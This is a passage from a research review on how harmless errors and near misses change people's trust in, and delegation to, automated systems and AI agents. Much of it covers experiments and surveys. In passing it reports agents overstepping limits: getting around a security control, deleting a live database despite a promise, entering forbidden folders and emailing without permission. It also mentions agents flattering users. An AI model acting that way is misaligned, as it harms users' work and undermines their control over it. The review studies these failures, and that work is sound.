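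### Why the same near miss reassures some people and alarms others

People can also react to near misses in opposite ways, which averages can hide. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* (2017) introduced the Near-Miss Appraisal Scale, a questionnaire to measure how much a person tends to read near misses as signs of vulnerability or resilience. Its developers wrote 21 questions, gave them to 298 people on the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, and kept the 10 that worked best.

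For each question with several possible answers, the statistical model in the title estimates how strong a person's leaning has to be before they are likely to give each answer, and how sharply the question separates people with different leanings. Researchers learn little from a question that nearly everyone answers the same way, or that people answer almost at random, so such a question is a good candidate for removal.

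The developers also checked whether the scale was simply measuring a taste for risk or locus of control, which is how far people believe that their own actions decide what happens to them. The scale measured something distinct from both, and it predicted how people responded to a scenario about a near-miss disaster. This shows only that a questionnaire can predict answers to a hypothetical question. But if the trait is real, a near miss could make half of an agent's users bolder and half more careful, and a study that reported only the average would find no effect.

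A taste for risk does not seem to explain the near-miss effect itself either. In Dillon and Tinsley's *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), people were about equally willing to take risks whatever they had read, but reading about a harmless near miss made them more optimistic, and this optimism partly explained why they took fewer precautions.

*Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events* (Kirshner, 2021) offers a rival to the felt-risk account. It proposes that people who hear of a near miss neglect the base rate, giving too little weight to how often such things go wrong in general and too much to the details of the case in front of them. Both accounts predict riskier choices, but in the felt-risk account people know the base rate and feel safe anyway, whereas in Kirshner's they hardly use it.

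Kirshner tested this in four studies, drawing on construal level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time, in space or in other ways. People who thought more abstractly rated the manager in a near miss more harshly, and so did people Kirshner had prompted to think abstractly. The third study applied the idea to personal decisions about natural disasters and found evidence of base-rate neglect. The fourth varied how long ago the near miss had happened.

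Later evidence has weakened support for construal level theory, the theory behind this. *Effects of psychological distance on mental abstraction*, a replication project across many laboratories, found that distance in time barely changes how abstractly people think. The effect was 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original study. For distance in space, it was 0.04, compared with 0.55. This mainly undermines Kirshner's fourth study, which relied on distance in time. The second study used other means to prompt abstract thinking. Base-rate neglect could also occur even if construal level theory were entirely wrong.

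Dillon acknowledges both reactions more in later writing than in the early papers. In an article on PreventionWeb, a website about disaster risk, Dillon says that a near miss has "some plasticity in interpretation" and that people can take it as evidence either that a threat is serious or that it is irrelevant.

### Near misses in computer security

The two experiments closest to software are in *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas*, by Rosoff, Cui and John (2013). Participants imagined choosing between a safer and a riskier response to a security problem. In the first experiment, some of them recalled an earlier near miss, and the researchers described the consequences as either gains or losses. When the consequences were described as gains, participants who recalled the near miss were more likely to choose the safer response. This is the opposite of the near-miss effect, although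 Heinrich and colleagues cite the study alongside those in which near misses led people to take more risk.

The second experiment described all consequences as losses and gave each participant one of three past experiences: a false alarm, a near miss, or an attack in which they had lost data. People were most likely to choose the safe response after the attack and least likely after the false alarm, with the near miss in between. The experiment had no comparison group without a past experience, so this ordering can't show whether the near miss made people more or less careful than they would otherwise have been.

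The contrast with false alarms matters most for AI agents, because users can easily mistake a lucky escape for an error that was never dangerous. If people respond to agents as they did to these security problems, a user who mistakes a near miss for a false alarm will be less careful than one who recognizes it. Dillon and Tinsley describe a different route to complacency, in which people know they had a lucky escape but still feel safer.

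In the experiments on security software and hurricanes, people could mostly just accept a risk or avoid it. The user in the folder example can also reduce the risk, by forbidding the agent to delete anything outside one project or by making a backup before each session. Someone who does this and then delegates more work may be running less risk than before, but a researcher who measured only delegation would conclude that they had become less cautious.

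The agent may change too. A roulette wheel's odds are the same after a thousand spins, but a developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight. The new version may no longer make the old mistake, or it may make mistakes the user has never seen.

In one version of Liang and colleagues' game, players saw only the disasters in their own village, so the cautious players who had moved to safety lost sight of the danger. With an agent, the less cautious users lose sight of it instead, because a user who checks less after a near miss will notice fewer of the errors that might have changed their mind.

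## Experiments on trust after automation and AI errors that do no harm

In most near-miss experiments, the danger comes from something nobody controls, such as a storm or a roulette wheel. When an AI agent deletes the wrong folder, the danger comes from the agent itself, and the user has just learned that it makes mistakes. Experiments with fallible machines are closer to that situation. In most of them, people trust a machine less after a harmless error, or about as much as before. Little evidence suggests that they trust it more than if it had made no error.

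### A memory aid that is sometimes wrong

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) gave 75 adults a memory test with help from a computer program (the "aid") that was sometimes wrong. Participants first looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. In each of 40 trials, they then saw two pictures and chose the one they remembered seeing before. After reading the aid's recommendation, they could keep or change their answer. The screen then showed whether their final answer was right, and they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that it was imperfect, but not how imperfect, and they earned a bonus of $1 to $5 for good performance.

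Because there were only two pictures, anyone who learned whether the final answer was right could also work out whether the aid had been right. The table shows how much trust changed, on average, from one trial to the next. (Yang and colleagues left out two other combinations because they hardly ever occurred.)

| First answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
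| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |

The fourth row shows the harmless error, in which the aid recommends the wrong picture and the participant ignores it. In the fifth row, the participant follows the bad advice and gives up a right answer. Trust fell by 3.7 points after the harmless error and by 5.0 after the harmful one. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = .01), but it is fairly small, about a third of a standard deviation. In both cases participants learned the same thing about the aid, that it had picked the wrong picture, so this looks like outcome bias. Yang and colleagues conclude that people partly forgive an error that doesn't spoil the result.

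Harmless errors still reduced trust, though by less than harmful ones. Trust fell by an average of 3.7 points after a harmless error and rose by 1.2 after a trial in which the participant and the aid were both right from the start. The participant's first and final answers were right in both kinds of trial, so the aid's mistake made a difference of 4.9 points. At these rates, the aid would need about three faultless trials to make up for a harmless error and about four for a harmful one.

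Participants decided for themselves whether to follow the aid, which weakens the comparison between harmful and harmless errors. They may have followed it mostly when they trusted it a lot, and high trust can fall further, so the real effect of the outcome could be smaller than 1.3 points. It could also be larger, because participants probably ignored the aid mostly when they found the pictures easy to tell apart, and a wrong recommendation looks worse on an easy pair than on a hard one.

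Yang and colleagues, like several teams before them, also found that one failure moves trust more than one success does. This roughly follows Bayes' theorem, so it need not be an overreaction. Suppose someone thinks the aid is right 75% of the time. Under the Beta distribution used earlier for the agent's error rate, one failure should lower that estimate three times as much as one success raises it, because failures are less expected. The changes in trust on trials with a right answer at both ends, −3.7 after a failure and +1.2 after a success, have almost exactly that ratio. Average trust after the last trial also rose with the aid's reliability, from 57 in the group whose aid was right 70% of the time to 74 in the 80% group and 82 in the 90% group.

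Participants in this experiment also had a good reason to trust the aid less even after a harmless error. They already knew roughly how bad the consequences of a wrong answer would be, so they learned nothing from the good outcome about how dangerous the aid's errors were, only that it had made another one. For the same reason, a harmless error raised the estimated risk for the agent's user who already knew how often errors do harm.

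### A car that swerves

Participants in the memory test caught the error themselves, but *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) studied a failure that people could only notice and react to. The study put 40 drivers in a simulator of a car that drives itself on the highway. They were allowed to watch videos but remained responsible for safety and had to take over if something went wrong. On one of the drives, the car twice swerved into the neighboring lane for about 20 seconds, either near the beginning or near the end. Eight times during the drive, a voice on the intercom asked drivers how much they trusted the system at that moment, from 1 to 7.

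Trust fell by 31% on average after an early failure and by 35% after a late one, a difference that was not significant. The early failures left enough time to track recovery. Trust was already rising ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it continued to rise until it had fully recovered. Eye-tracking glasses showed that the drivers watched the road more after the failure and then returned to their videos. By the end of the drive, they were watching the road about as much as at the beginning.

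On a real road, a swerve into another lane at highway speed would probably count as a near miss, because it could easily end in a crash. Drivers reacted to the swerve as a warning, but only for a few minutes. Reactions also faded quickly in Liang and colleagues' disaster game.

The drivers' trust could have recovered simply because the car drove perfectly for about ten more minutes after the second early swerve, rather than because the swerves did no harm. No driver crashed, so the recovery can't be compared with recovery after a harmful error. Every driver also experienced a failure on this drive, so there was no failure-free group for comparison. Trust in a self-driving car tends to grow with use, and drivers who had seen no swerve might have ended up trusting the car more than they did at the start. If so, the swerves left trust lower than it would otherwise have been, even though it "fully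 recovered" to its starting level.

In an earlier drive in the same experiment, the car made much smaller errors, drifting toward the lane marking four times without crossing it. Trust averaged 3.8 in that drive, compared with 5.7 in a drive in good conditions. Drivers took over an average of 3.3 times instead of 1.3, and they spent 27% of the time looking at videos instead of 42%. But the drive with the drifting also had heavy rain and poor visibility, and the drivers believed that half their pay depended on how well they drove. Any of these could have made them more careful, so the experiment can't show what effect the drifting had by itself.

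Other errors by a self-driving car seem not to affect trust. In an experiment in *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), participants repeatedly saw a car give mistaken explanations of its driving. Their trust in autonomous vehicles was about the same afterwards as before, although they felt they understood the vehicles' decisions less well. However, the questions were about autonomous vehicles in general, so participants could have lost trust in that car while still trusting others.

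### A robot that succeeds on the second try

In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 326 people to bet money rather than rate their trust, which involves no financial risk. Participants watched videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the trash. Before each video, they bet $2 of their $10 payment on either the robot or a coin toss, and said how confident they were. The researchers combined the two answers into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot).

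The first video differed between groups. One group saw the robot succeed at once. Five groups saw it fail in different ways, for example by pushing the bottle around without gripping it, freezing for 15 seconds, or throwing away a stapler instead. Another five saw the same failures, but the robot then put the bottle in the trash.

When the video ended with the robot's failure, its score fell by 1.6 points on average. When the robot failed and then succeeded, its score rose by about 1.1, compared with 1.3 when it succeeded at once. Violette and colleagues found no significant differences among the six groups that saw a success. Of the machine experiments, this one comes closest to directly comparing a corrected error with no error, and it shows neither a warning effect nor a reassuring one.

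With only about 30 people per group, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Judging by the standard errors, the true gain after a recovered failure could be anywhere from about 1.7 points smaller to 1.3 points larger than after a plain success. The gain also varied with the type of failure. The robot that fumbled its grip and then succeeded gained only 0.2 points, while the one that froze and then succeeded gained 1.6, more than the robot that made no error.

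Most of these failures were never dangerous. A robot that can't grip a bottle wastes a few seconds, and the people watching the video lost nothing. In the folder example, these failures are more like deleting temporary files than deleting a folder that happened to be backed up.

When the robot threw away a reusable thermos and left the bottle on the table, 42% of the people who saw it thought it had succeeded, and its score barely changed. People can treat an error as a warning only if they notice it. This also applies when an agent deletes a file whose name is similar to that of the file it should have deleted.

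### A human adviser whose mistakes were corrected

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, reached a very different result from the robot experiment. Their 157 participants played students choosing courses with an academic adviser. In half of the versions, the student picked a course that broke the rules and the adviser didn't notice. Every such error was caught before the end, so all the students left with a valid schedule. Depending on the version, the adviser found the error by checking a rule book or asking an AI assistant, or the assistant flagged it automatically.

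The experiment shows how people react when they see a human adviser's error corrected. The AI never made a mistake, so the experiment doesn't show how people react when an AI does.

Participants trusted the adviser less after a harmless error. They were also less willing to use the adviser again, which is the closest measure here to delegation.

| How the error came to light | Willingness to reuse the adviser, from 1 to 7, with no error | After a corrected error | Difference |
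|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser checked a rule book | 6.36 | 4.39 | −1.97 |
| Adviser asked the AI to check | 6.10 | 4.89 | −1.21 |
| AI flagged it automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | −0.61 |

The overall drop is clear (p < .001). It appears smaller when the AI was involved, as one might expect if a safeguard reassured people, but the differences between the three versions of the experiment are not statistically significant. Each version had only 22 to 29 participants, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Participants also did not trust the AI assistant more for catching the errors. Kim and colleagues suggest that a correction shows that the process can recover from mistakes but also reveals that the adviser needs help.

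One possible reason people would forgive a robot that fumbles a bottle but not an adviser who overlooks a rule is that anyone watching the robot can see that the bottle is in the trash. The students couldn't check the schedule, so they had to judge the adviser by signs of competence, and the error was a bad sign. A person delegating to an agent is more like the students if they don't fully understand the task, and more like the people watching the robot if they can open the folder and look. No experiment seems to have tested this explanation, and the two studies differ in many other ways.

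### Algorithm aversion

A well-known line of research predicts that people will avoid machines they have seen make errors. In the experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants chose whether their pay would depend on future forecasts from a statistical algorithm or from a human. Those who had seen the algorithm at work were less likely to choose it, even if they had just watched it do better than the human. Participants also lost confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human who made the same mistake.

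If users treat agents this way, they should delegate less after an agent deletes a folder, whether or not a backup exists. This conflicts with the near-miss effect, which predicts that users delegate more after a lucky escape. But algorithm aversion doesn't strictly contradict outcome bias, because a user could trust an agent less after any error and still mind a harmless error less than a harmful one, as the people in the memory test did.

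Algorithm aversion also concerns a choice between a machine and a person. But a user who loses confidence in an agent may have no human assistant, and doing the job by hand takes time, so the user might keep delegating despite trusting the agent less.

A later literature review in *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* concludes that resistance to advice from AI is not universal and varies with the task, the user's expertise and what the user expects. It also weakens when people have a little control over an imperfect algorithm or see that the algorithm can learn. People who use agents often have some control, since they can restrict what the agent may access or undo what it did. In an experiment in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants took longer to accept advice from an algorithm than from a human but agreed with both equally often.

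In *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, Han and Ko (2025) followed 294 people through three rounds of simulated financial advice. One piece of bad advice lowered trust sharply, and people who knew more about finance reacted more strongly. An explanation after the error restored trust, and there were signs that it raised trust above its starting level. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that an error can leave people more trusting than before. However, the explanation seems to have caused the increase, and the experiment did not compare bad advice that cost money with bad advice that turned out well by chance.

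Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured delegation itself in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. In each of 30 rounds, 240 participants chose whether to answer a question themselves or let an AI answer it for them. The AI was right 30% of the time in the ten rounds about grammar, 60% in the ten about travel plans and 90% in the ten about pictures. After every round, participants saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

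Biswas and colleagues compared these answers with Bayes' theorem, using the same Beta distribution as in the calculations for the agent. To find out how firmly each person held their initial belief, they asked how one right or wrong answer would change it. Suppose someone gives the AI an 80% chance of being right, and holds that belief as firmly as if it came from ten earlier answers. One error should lower it to 8/11, or 73%. Participants typically moved only about half as far as they should have, which in this case would mean stopping at about 76%. Algorithm aversion would suggest an overreaction to errors, but these people underreacted to the AI's performance overall. (The estimate combines reactions to right and wrong answers, so a stronger reaction to errors could be hidden in it.)

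People who thought the AI was more accurate delegated more. A 10-point drop in believed accuracy was associated with about 16% lower odds of delegating, which would take someone who delegates half the time down to about 46%. If a point of trust affects delegation about as much as a point of believed accuracy, the 3.7-point drop in trust after a harmless error in the memory test would lower delegation from 50% to about 48%, and the extra 1.3-point drop after a harmful error would lower it by about another half a percentage point. These estimates are rough, but a single error in a low-stakes task seems to change behavior very little, whether or not it does harm.

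Beliefs also carried over from one kind of task to the next, even though the AI's accuracy differed greatly between them. People who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher began the next with one about 3 points higher. An agent's mistake with files might therefore make a user slightly more careful about letting it send email.

### The missing experiment on AI agents

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied whether an AI agent's error does harm, is caught or can be undone, and then measured how much people delegate to the agent. Mittal and colleagues asked people how likely they would be to delegate similar tasks again after various failures, but they used a survey rather than an experiment of this kind.

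*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) comes closest to addressing reversibility, though it was not designed to study errors. Twenty computer science students used a real agent, OpenClaw, for five everyday tasks. The agent found a deadline in a folder of documents, sent an email to a professor, compared internship offers, planned a schedule and checked which version of an assignment was ready to submit. The students rated their trust in the agent at 3.1 out of 5 for the email, compared with 3.8 to 4.0 for the other tasks. For the email, they also felt more strongly that the agent should have asked before acting (4.7, compared with 2.4 to 2.9). All 20 complained that it had sent the email without asking, including one who acknowledged telling it to.

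Pochampally and colleagues suggest that trust fell because an email can't be unsent and somebody else sees it. The stakes alone don't seem to explain the fall, since submitting the wrong version of an assignment would have mattered more than sending a clumsy email. But the tasks differed in several ways. The students rated the agent's success on the email at 3.7 out of 5, compared with at least 4.3 on every other task, which could explain part of the fall in trust. Pochampally and colleagues call for an experiment that varies reversibility and visibility separately while keeping the stakes the same.

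A similar experiment on harmless errors could give all participants the same agent and tasks, then randomly assign them to see no error, an error that a lucky backup made harmless, one that a permission rule blocked, one that the user reversed, or one that destroyed some work. Participants would then choose how much of the next job to delegate and how closely to check the agent's work.

If each person made only one decision, the experiment would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 50%, as in the invented example at the beginning. The robot experiment had about 30 per group. Having each person make several decisions would reduce the number of people needed and show whether the effect fades as quickly as it did in the driving simulator.

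### Which comparison each experiment makes

The table sorts the experiments by the three comparisons introduced at the beginning. A dash means that the experiment did not make that comparison.

| Experiment | Compared with the same people before | Compared with no error | Compared with a harmful or unrepaired error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, memory aid | Less trust | Less trust | More trust |
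| Violette and colleagues, robot | More confidence, after seeing it succeed | No clear difference | More confidence |
| Ebinger and colleagues, self-driving car | Less trust, then full recovery | – | – |
| *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, mistaken explanations | No clear change | – | – |
| Kim and colleagues, human adviser | – | Less trust and less willingness to reuse | – |

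The experiments on algorithm aversion, financial advice and belief updating don't fit in the table because they did not separate harmless errors from harmful ones. In the algorithm aversion experiments, people who hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes hadn't seen it succeed either, so comparing them with people who had seen mistakes doesn't isolate the effect of the mistakes.

The near-miss effect concerns the middle column, where two experiments found the opposite and one found no clear difference. These results don't refute the effect, because the Mars rover experiment gave both groups the same data on failures and the experiments with machines did not. In those, people who saw a harmless error had seen a worse record than people who saw none, so they had good reason to be less trusting. In a closer equivalent for AI agents, researchers would tell all participants how often the agent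 makes mistakes and how often those mistakes destroy work, then tell only half of them about the folder that an hour-old backup saved.

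## Surveys and user studies of people who delegate to AI agents

Several researchers have asked people who already use agents how they react when one goes wrong, Mittal and colleagues in the most detail. They found that people who had been through a failure were more willing to delegate afterwards than people who had only imagined one, which at first sight suggests that errors make users bolder.

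Mittal and colleagues first collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and drew up a list of 23 kinds of "delegation failure", in which an agent carries out a task in a way its user didn't expect. The list includes serious lapses, such as getting around a security control, but also flattering the user and asking for permission too often. In July and August 2026, 73 people took an online survey about these failures. Most were heavy users. On a scale where 5 meant "many times a day", they averaged 4.73 for using agents and 4.59 for delegating to them.

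Each participant considered five kinds of failure, which produced 365 sets of ratings. For each kind, they read a definition and a story of about 150 words that a language model had written from real Reddit posts. They said whether they had ever experienced anything like it, then rated from 1 to 5 how serious the failure was, how easy it was to notice, and how likely they were to delegate similar tasks afterwards. The table shows how ratings from participants who had not experienced the failure differed from ratings by those who had.

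| Had this kind of failure happened to them? | Sets of ratings | Seriousness | Ease of noticing | Willingness to delegate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 187 | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| No, but they could imagine it | 114 | +0.60 | −0.48 | −0.87 |
| No, and they didn't expect it to | 64 | +0.84 | −0.34 (not significant) | −0.98 |

These figures are coefficients (b) from a statistical model. Each is an average difference in points on the five-point scale, adjusted for some people giving higher ratings than others and some failures being worse than others. A difference of 0.60 in seriousness is a little over half the step from "slightly serious" to "moderately serious". A difference of 0.87 in willingness is most of the step from "somewhat likely" to "neither likely nor unlikely". That is large for this survey, since the failure that put people off most, getting around a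 security control, scored only 0.90 points below the other failures.

Willingness ratings averaged close to 3, the middle of the scale. By a rough calculation, the average was about 3.4 among people who had experienced a failure and about 2.6 among people who could only imagine one. Those who had experienced a failure were therefore only mildly inclined to continue.

Both groups described their willingness after a failure. People who had experienced one described how they felt after their most recent case, while the others predicted how they would feel. Nobody rated how willing they had been beforehand, or how willing they were without a failure in mind, so the survey makes none of the three comparisons introduced at the beginning. People who had been through a failure reported a milder reaction than the others expected to have, but this does not show that failures increase delegation.

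A rating of willingness to delegate can also miss changes in how closely people check an agent's work, as one participant's account shows. An agent had gone beyond what this person asked for, so they discarded all of its changes with Git and did the job by hand. They called the failure slightly serious and said they were somewhat likely to delegate again. After reverting the error, they still handed over similar work, but they had started to spell out the limits of each task and to review every change, "rather than trusting the agent's summary of what it changed".

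The extra checking might not cover everything the agent does. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, distinguishes reviewing an agent's code from approving its actions, because the effects of an action may never appear in the code. A developer who reads every changed line would notice an unwanted edit but could miss a command that emptied a database.

### Risks people read about and risks they live with

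Mittal and colleagues suggest that their result follows the description–experience gap, a finding from decision research that people tend to give a rare outcome more weight when they read its probability than when they learn it from experience.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, showed the gap with 100 students in Haifa. In one problem, students chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32, with each point worth 2 cents. One group read these odds. Another saw two buttons, one for each option, and could press them as often as they liked to see the results before choosing one for real. The gamble was slightly worse on average, but 72% of the students who pressed the buttons took it, compared with 36% of those who read the odds.

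Much of the difference came from how little the students sampled. Across the six problems, they typically pressed each button about seven times, and an event with a 10% chance per press has a 48% chance of not appearing in seven presses. In this problem, all 12 students who saw the big loss less often than the odds implied took the gamble. Only six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as the odds implied did so, close to the rate among students who read the odds. The students also gave more weight to recent results. The second half of a student's presses predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

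Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, recount how researchers have since argued about whether such unrepresentative samples fully explain the gap. The gap is well established, and Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, report that it averages about 19 percentage points when people choose between a safe option and a risky one.

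This explanation doesn't fit the agent survey neatly. The students who took the gamble most often had seen too few big losses, whereas the experienced group in the survey had, by definition, seen the failure they were rating. The explanation fits better if the rare event is lasting damage rather than the failure itself. Suppose one in 20 edits outside an assigned project destroys some work. A user who has seen five such edits has a 77% chance of never having seen any damage, and might come to think of them as harmless, unlike somebody who has just read a story about one that went badly.

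If that is what happened, it is close to the near-miss effect, but part of it would be reasonable. A user who starts with no idea how often these errors do harm, represented by the Beta(1,1) prior used earlier, should lower their estimate of the chance of harm from 1/2 to 1/7 after five harmless errors. That is still well above the true figure of 1/20. It would be a mistake to conclude that the chance is close to zero.

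Experience can also make people more careful. Hertwig and Wulff describe a study of young drivers who, after a severe collision, made fewer rapid starts, hard stops and sharp turns for at least two months. In the third month, their risky driving increased again, though not to its earlier level. By contrast, according to *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), people in laboratory gambles with small stakes choose for a few rounds after a rare event as if it had become less likely, and 12 to 15 rounds after it as if it had become more likely. A user's answer about an agent's error could therefore depend on how long ago the error happened and how much harm it did. The participants in Mittal and colleagues' survey rated their most recent case, however old it was.

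### Other explanations for the milder ratings

The survey could not include people who had given up on agents. The experienced group therefore lacks the reactions of anyone who stopped because of a bad failure, while the group that only imagined the failure has no similar gap. The statistical model can't correct for this because it can only adjust for differences among people who took part.

Dropouts could explain a good part of the result, but probably not all of it. If everyone who gave up would have rated their willingness at 1, then, using the rough averages above, more than a third of the people who experienced a failure would have had to give up to account for the whole difference of 0.87. If 14% had given up, including them would reduce the difference to about 0.5.

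The two groups were also rating different events. Experienced users rated their own latest case, while the others had little to base a rating on except the story they had just read. Some of the stories were alarming, such as one in which an agent that had promised not to run anything destructive deleted a company's entire live database. The stories came from Reddit, where people are more likely to post about a disaster than about a skipped test. The same user might well have given the milder rating to an ordinary case of the same failure.

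Memory could also have softened the ratings, because someone who still uses agents every day may remember having been willing to carry on, whatever they felt at the time. The participants' memories were patchy. When Mittal and colleagues asked them at the start to describe a time when an agent had let them down, only 36 of the 73 described a specific delegation failure. None mentioned excessive flattery, although 13 of the 16 people who later rated it said they had experienced it. Predictions can also be wrong, since people may expect a failure to put them off more than it would.

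Mittal and colleagues raise another possibility, that experienced users had found practical fixes. People who had experienced a failure more often proposed changing their instructions or checking the work by hand, while those who had only imagined one more often proposed restricting what the agent may do. If the fixes work, these experienced users have good reason to keep delegating.

Finally, willingness to delegate may lead people to experience failures, rather than the reverse. Someone who gives an agent a lot of file work will see more file errors than someone who gives it very little. Participants also thought the most serious kinds of failure were the hardest to spot, so the cases they reported may have been unusually mild.

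### The harmless errors within the survey

Mittal and colleagues did not separate errors that did lasting damage from errors that did none, and their stories include both. In one, an agent pushes unreviewed code to a shared branch, but "luckily" the project is only a hobby. In another, the agent goes into folders it was told to leave alone, and the user quickly catches it and reverses the changes. In a third, the user has set the agent to require approval and keeps refusing its requests.

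The seriousness rating doesn't show whether an error caused harm. A user might rate a harmless error as serious because it could have destroyed a month's work, or a harmful one as trivial because the lost file didn't matter. Not all the harmless cases would be near misses either, since some errors, such as flattering the user, don't come close to causing a disaster.

For each of the 187 failures they had experienced, survey participants described what had gone wrong and how they had recovered. Researchers could sort these accounts by whether the damage lasted and, if it didn't, whether luck, a check, a safeguard or a reversal was the reason, then compare how willing people were to delegate afterwards. If the accounts were split evenly between harmful and harmless errors, and the ratings were about as spread out as usual on a five-point scale, a difference of about half a point should be detectable.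 The comparison would be imperfect because errors that ended badly may have been worse to begin with, but it would be the first to examine outcome bias directly among people who use agents for real work.

### When the result is good but the user regrets it

A user can also object to an agent's action even when the result was fine. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for cases where the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but wishes it had not acted without permission. They identified the pattern in written comments from their 20 students.

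The pattern was strongest when the agent emailed a professor without asking. Most of the students who objected still thought the email was adequate or good. One wrote that sending it unchecked was risky but that the agent "did a good job with the information provided". The email went to a test account, as the students knew, so it could not have embarrassed anyone. If sending it was an error, it belongs with the errors described earlier that had no chance of doing harm.

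The students objected even though the email was acceptable, so they evidently cared about how the agent had behaved as well as the result. But this doesn't rule out outcome bias, because none of them saw the same unauthorized email turn out badly, for example by annoying the professor. If they had, they might have objected even more strongly, as the participants in the memory test did when an aid's error led them to a wrong answer.

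A smaller incident suggests that users can still react less strongly to an unexpected action when the result is good. While planning a schedule, the agent saved an extra file without mentioning it, and eight of the 20 students were surprised to find it. Trust for that task still averaged 3.85 out of 5, about the same as for every other task except the email. The study had no comparison group whose agent didn't save the extra file, so the surprise may have lowered trust a little without visibly changing these averages.

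All the students did the tasks in the same order, which makes it harder to say why the email stood out but lets us see what happened next. The table shows the first three tasks in order.

| Task | Trust, from 1 to 5 | Wanted the agent to ask before acting, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find a deadline | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| 2. Email a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| 3. Compare internships | 3.95 | 2.50 |

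The regret did not carry over to the internships. Trust returned to its earlier level at once, and the students wanted no more confirmation than they had before the email. They probably saw no need for approval when the agent was only giving advice, and would have wanted it again for another email, though they may have quickly forgotten about the first one. Measuring only general trust at the end of the session would not have revealed this.

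After the session, no student refused to use the agent again. Seven said they would use it for many everyday tasks, and nine would keep it to low-risk personal ones. Fifteen wanted better previews of what it was about to do. The students were new to delegating and the documents were invented, so what they said about future use isn't evidence of what they would do. Still, their answers resemble the behavior of the experienced user with Git, who kept delegating under tighter conditions.

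### Larger surveys

The question closest to near misses in a large survey is about a harmful error. Blackbox's *The Delegation Contract* reports the answers of 1,050 consumers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan, who imagined that an agent had made a costly mistake, such as booking a non-refundable hotel for the wrong date.

| What they would do next | Share |
|---|---|
| Keep using the agent for everything and treat the mistake as their own | 31% |
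| Keep using it, but not for anything financial | 55% |
| Stop using it | 14% |

So 69% expected to delegate less. The reported answers did not include delegating more, or delegating as much but checking more carefully, which many experienced users seem to do. Mittal and colleagues' results may suggest that people overestimate how strongly they will react. If so, the share who would actually cut back could be lower.

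Blackbox concludes that people can forgive a mistake when limits, approvals and ways of reversing it are in place. That is plausible, and 77% of respondents did want a human to approve an agent's actions. But testing the claim would take a second version of the question, in which the hotel gives a full refund, and Blackbox reports only the costly version. (Sumsub, which commissioned the survey, sells identity checks, and the article recommends verifying agents.)

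Other consumer surveys ask about delegation without connecting it to an error. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase by itself. In a poll of 1,000 American consumers who use AI, reported in Chain Store Age's *Survey*, 33% were comfortable letting it complete a purchase, and 40% of experiences with automated purchases were negative. The published figures don't show whether the people with bad experiences were the uncomfortable ones, and even that link wouldn't show that the experiences caused the discomfort.

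A survey by SailPoint, which sells software for controlling access to company systems, found that 96% of technology professionals considered agents a growing risk and that 98% of organizations planned to use more of them within a year. In the same survey, 80% said their agents had already taken unintended actions, CFO Dive reports. At least 78% of the organizations must therefore have had such an incident and still planned to use more agents.

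If 98% of all organizations planned to expand, then at least 90% of those that reported no unintended actions did too, so the survey doesn't show that harmless errors build confidence. It is also fairly small, with 353 respondents according to TechRadar's *Love and hate*, and the unintended actions include sharing inappropriate data, which may have done harm.

Sinch (2026), which sells communications software, found that 74% of businesses that had deployed a customer-facing agent had later shut one down or rolled it back. The rate was 81% among businesses that described their safeguards as fully mature. These businesses may have caught more errors, or they may have built better safeguards after shutting an agent down. Nearly a third of organizations named exposure of customer data as the leading cause, according to CX Dive, while 22% named invented answers or risks to the brand, and 16% could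 not work out what had gone wrong.

Businesses can withdraw an agent without delegating less overall. In the Asia-Pacific region, 83% of businesses had shut down or rolled back an agent, yet 99% planned to spend more in 2026 on AI for communicating with customers, according to a regional brochure from Sinch.

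## Field records from airlines, hurricanes and agent use

People don't always do what they say in surveys they would do, and a bad choice in a made-up scenario usually has little effect on them. Field records show how people and companies responded to real near misses. However, nobody assigns real near misses at random, so the people and companies that have them may also differ from the rest in other ways.

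### Airlines

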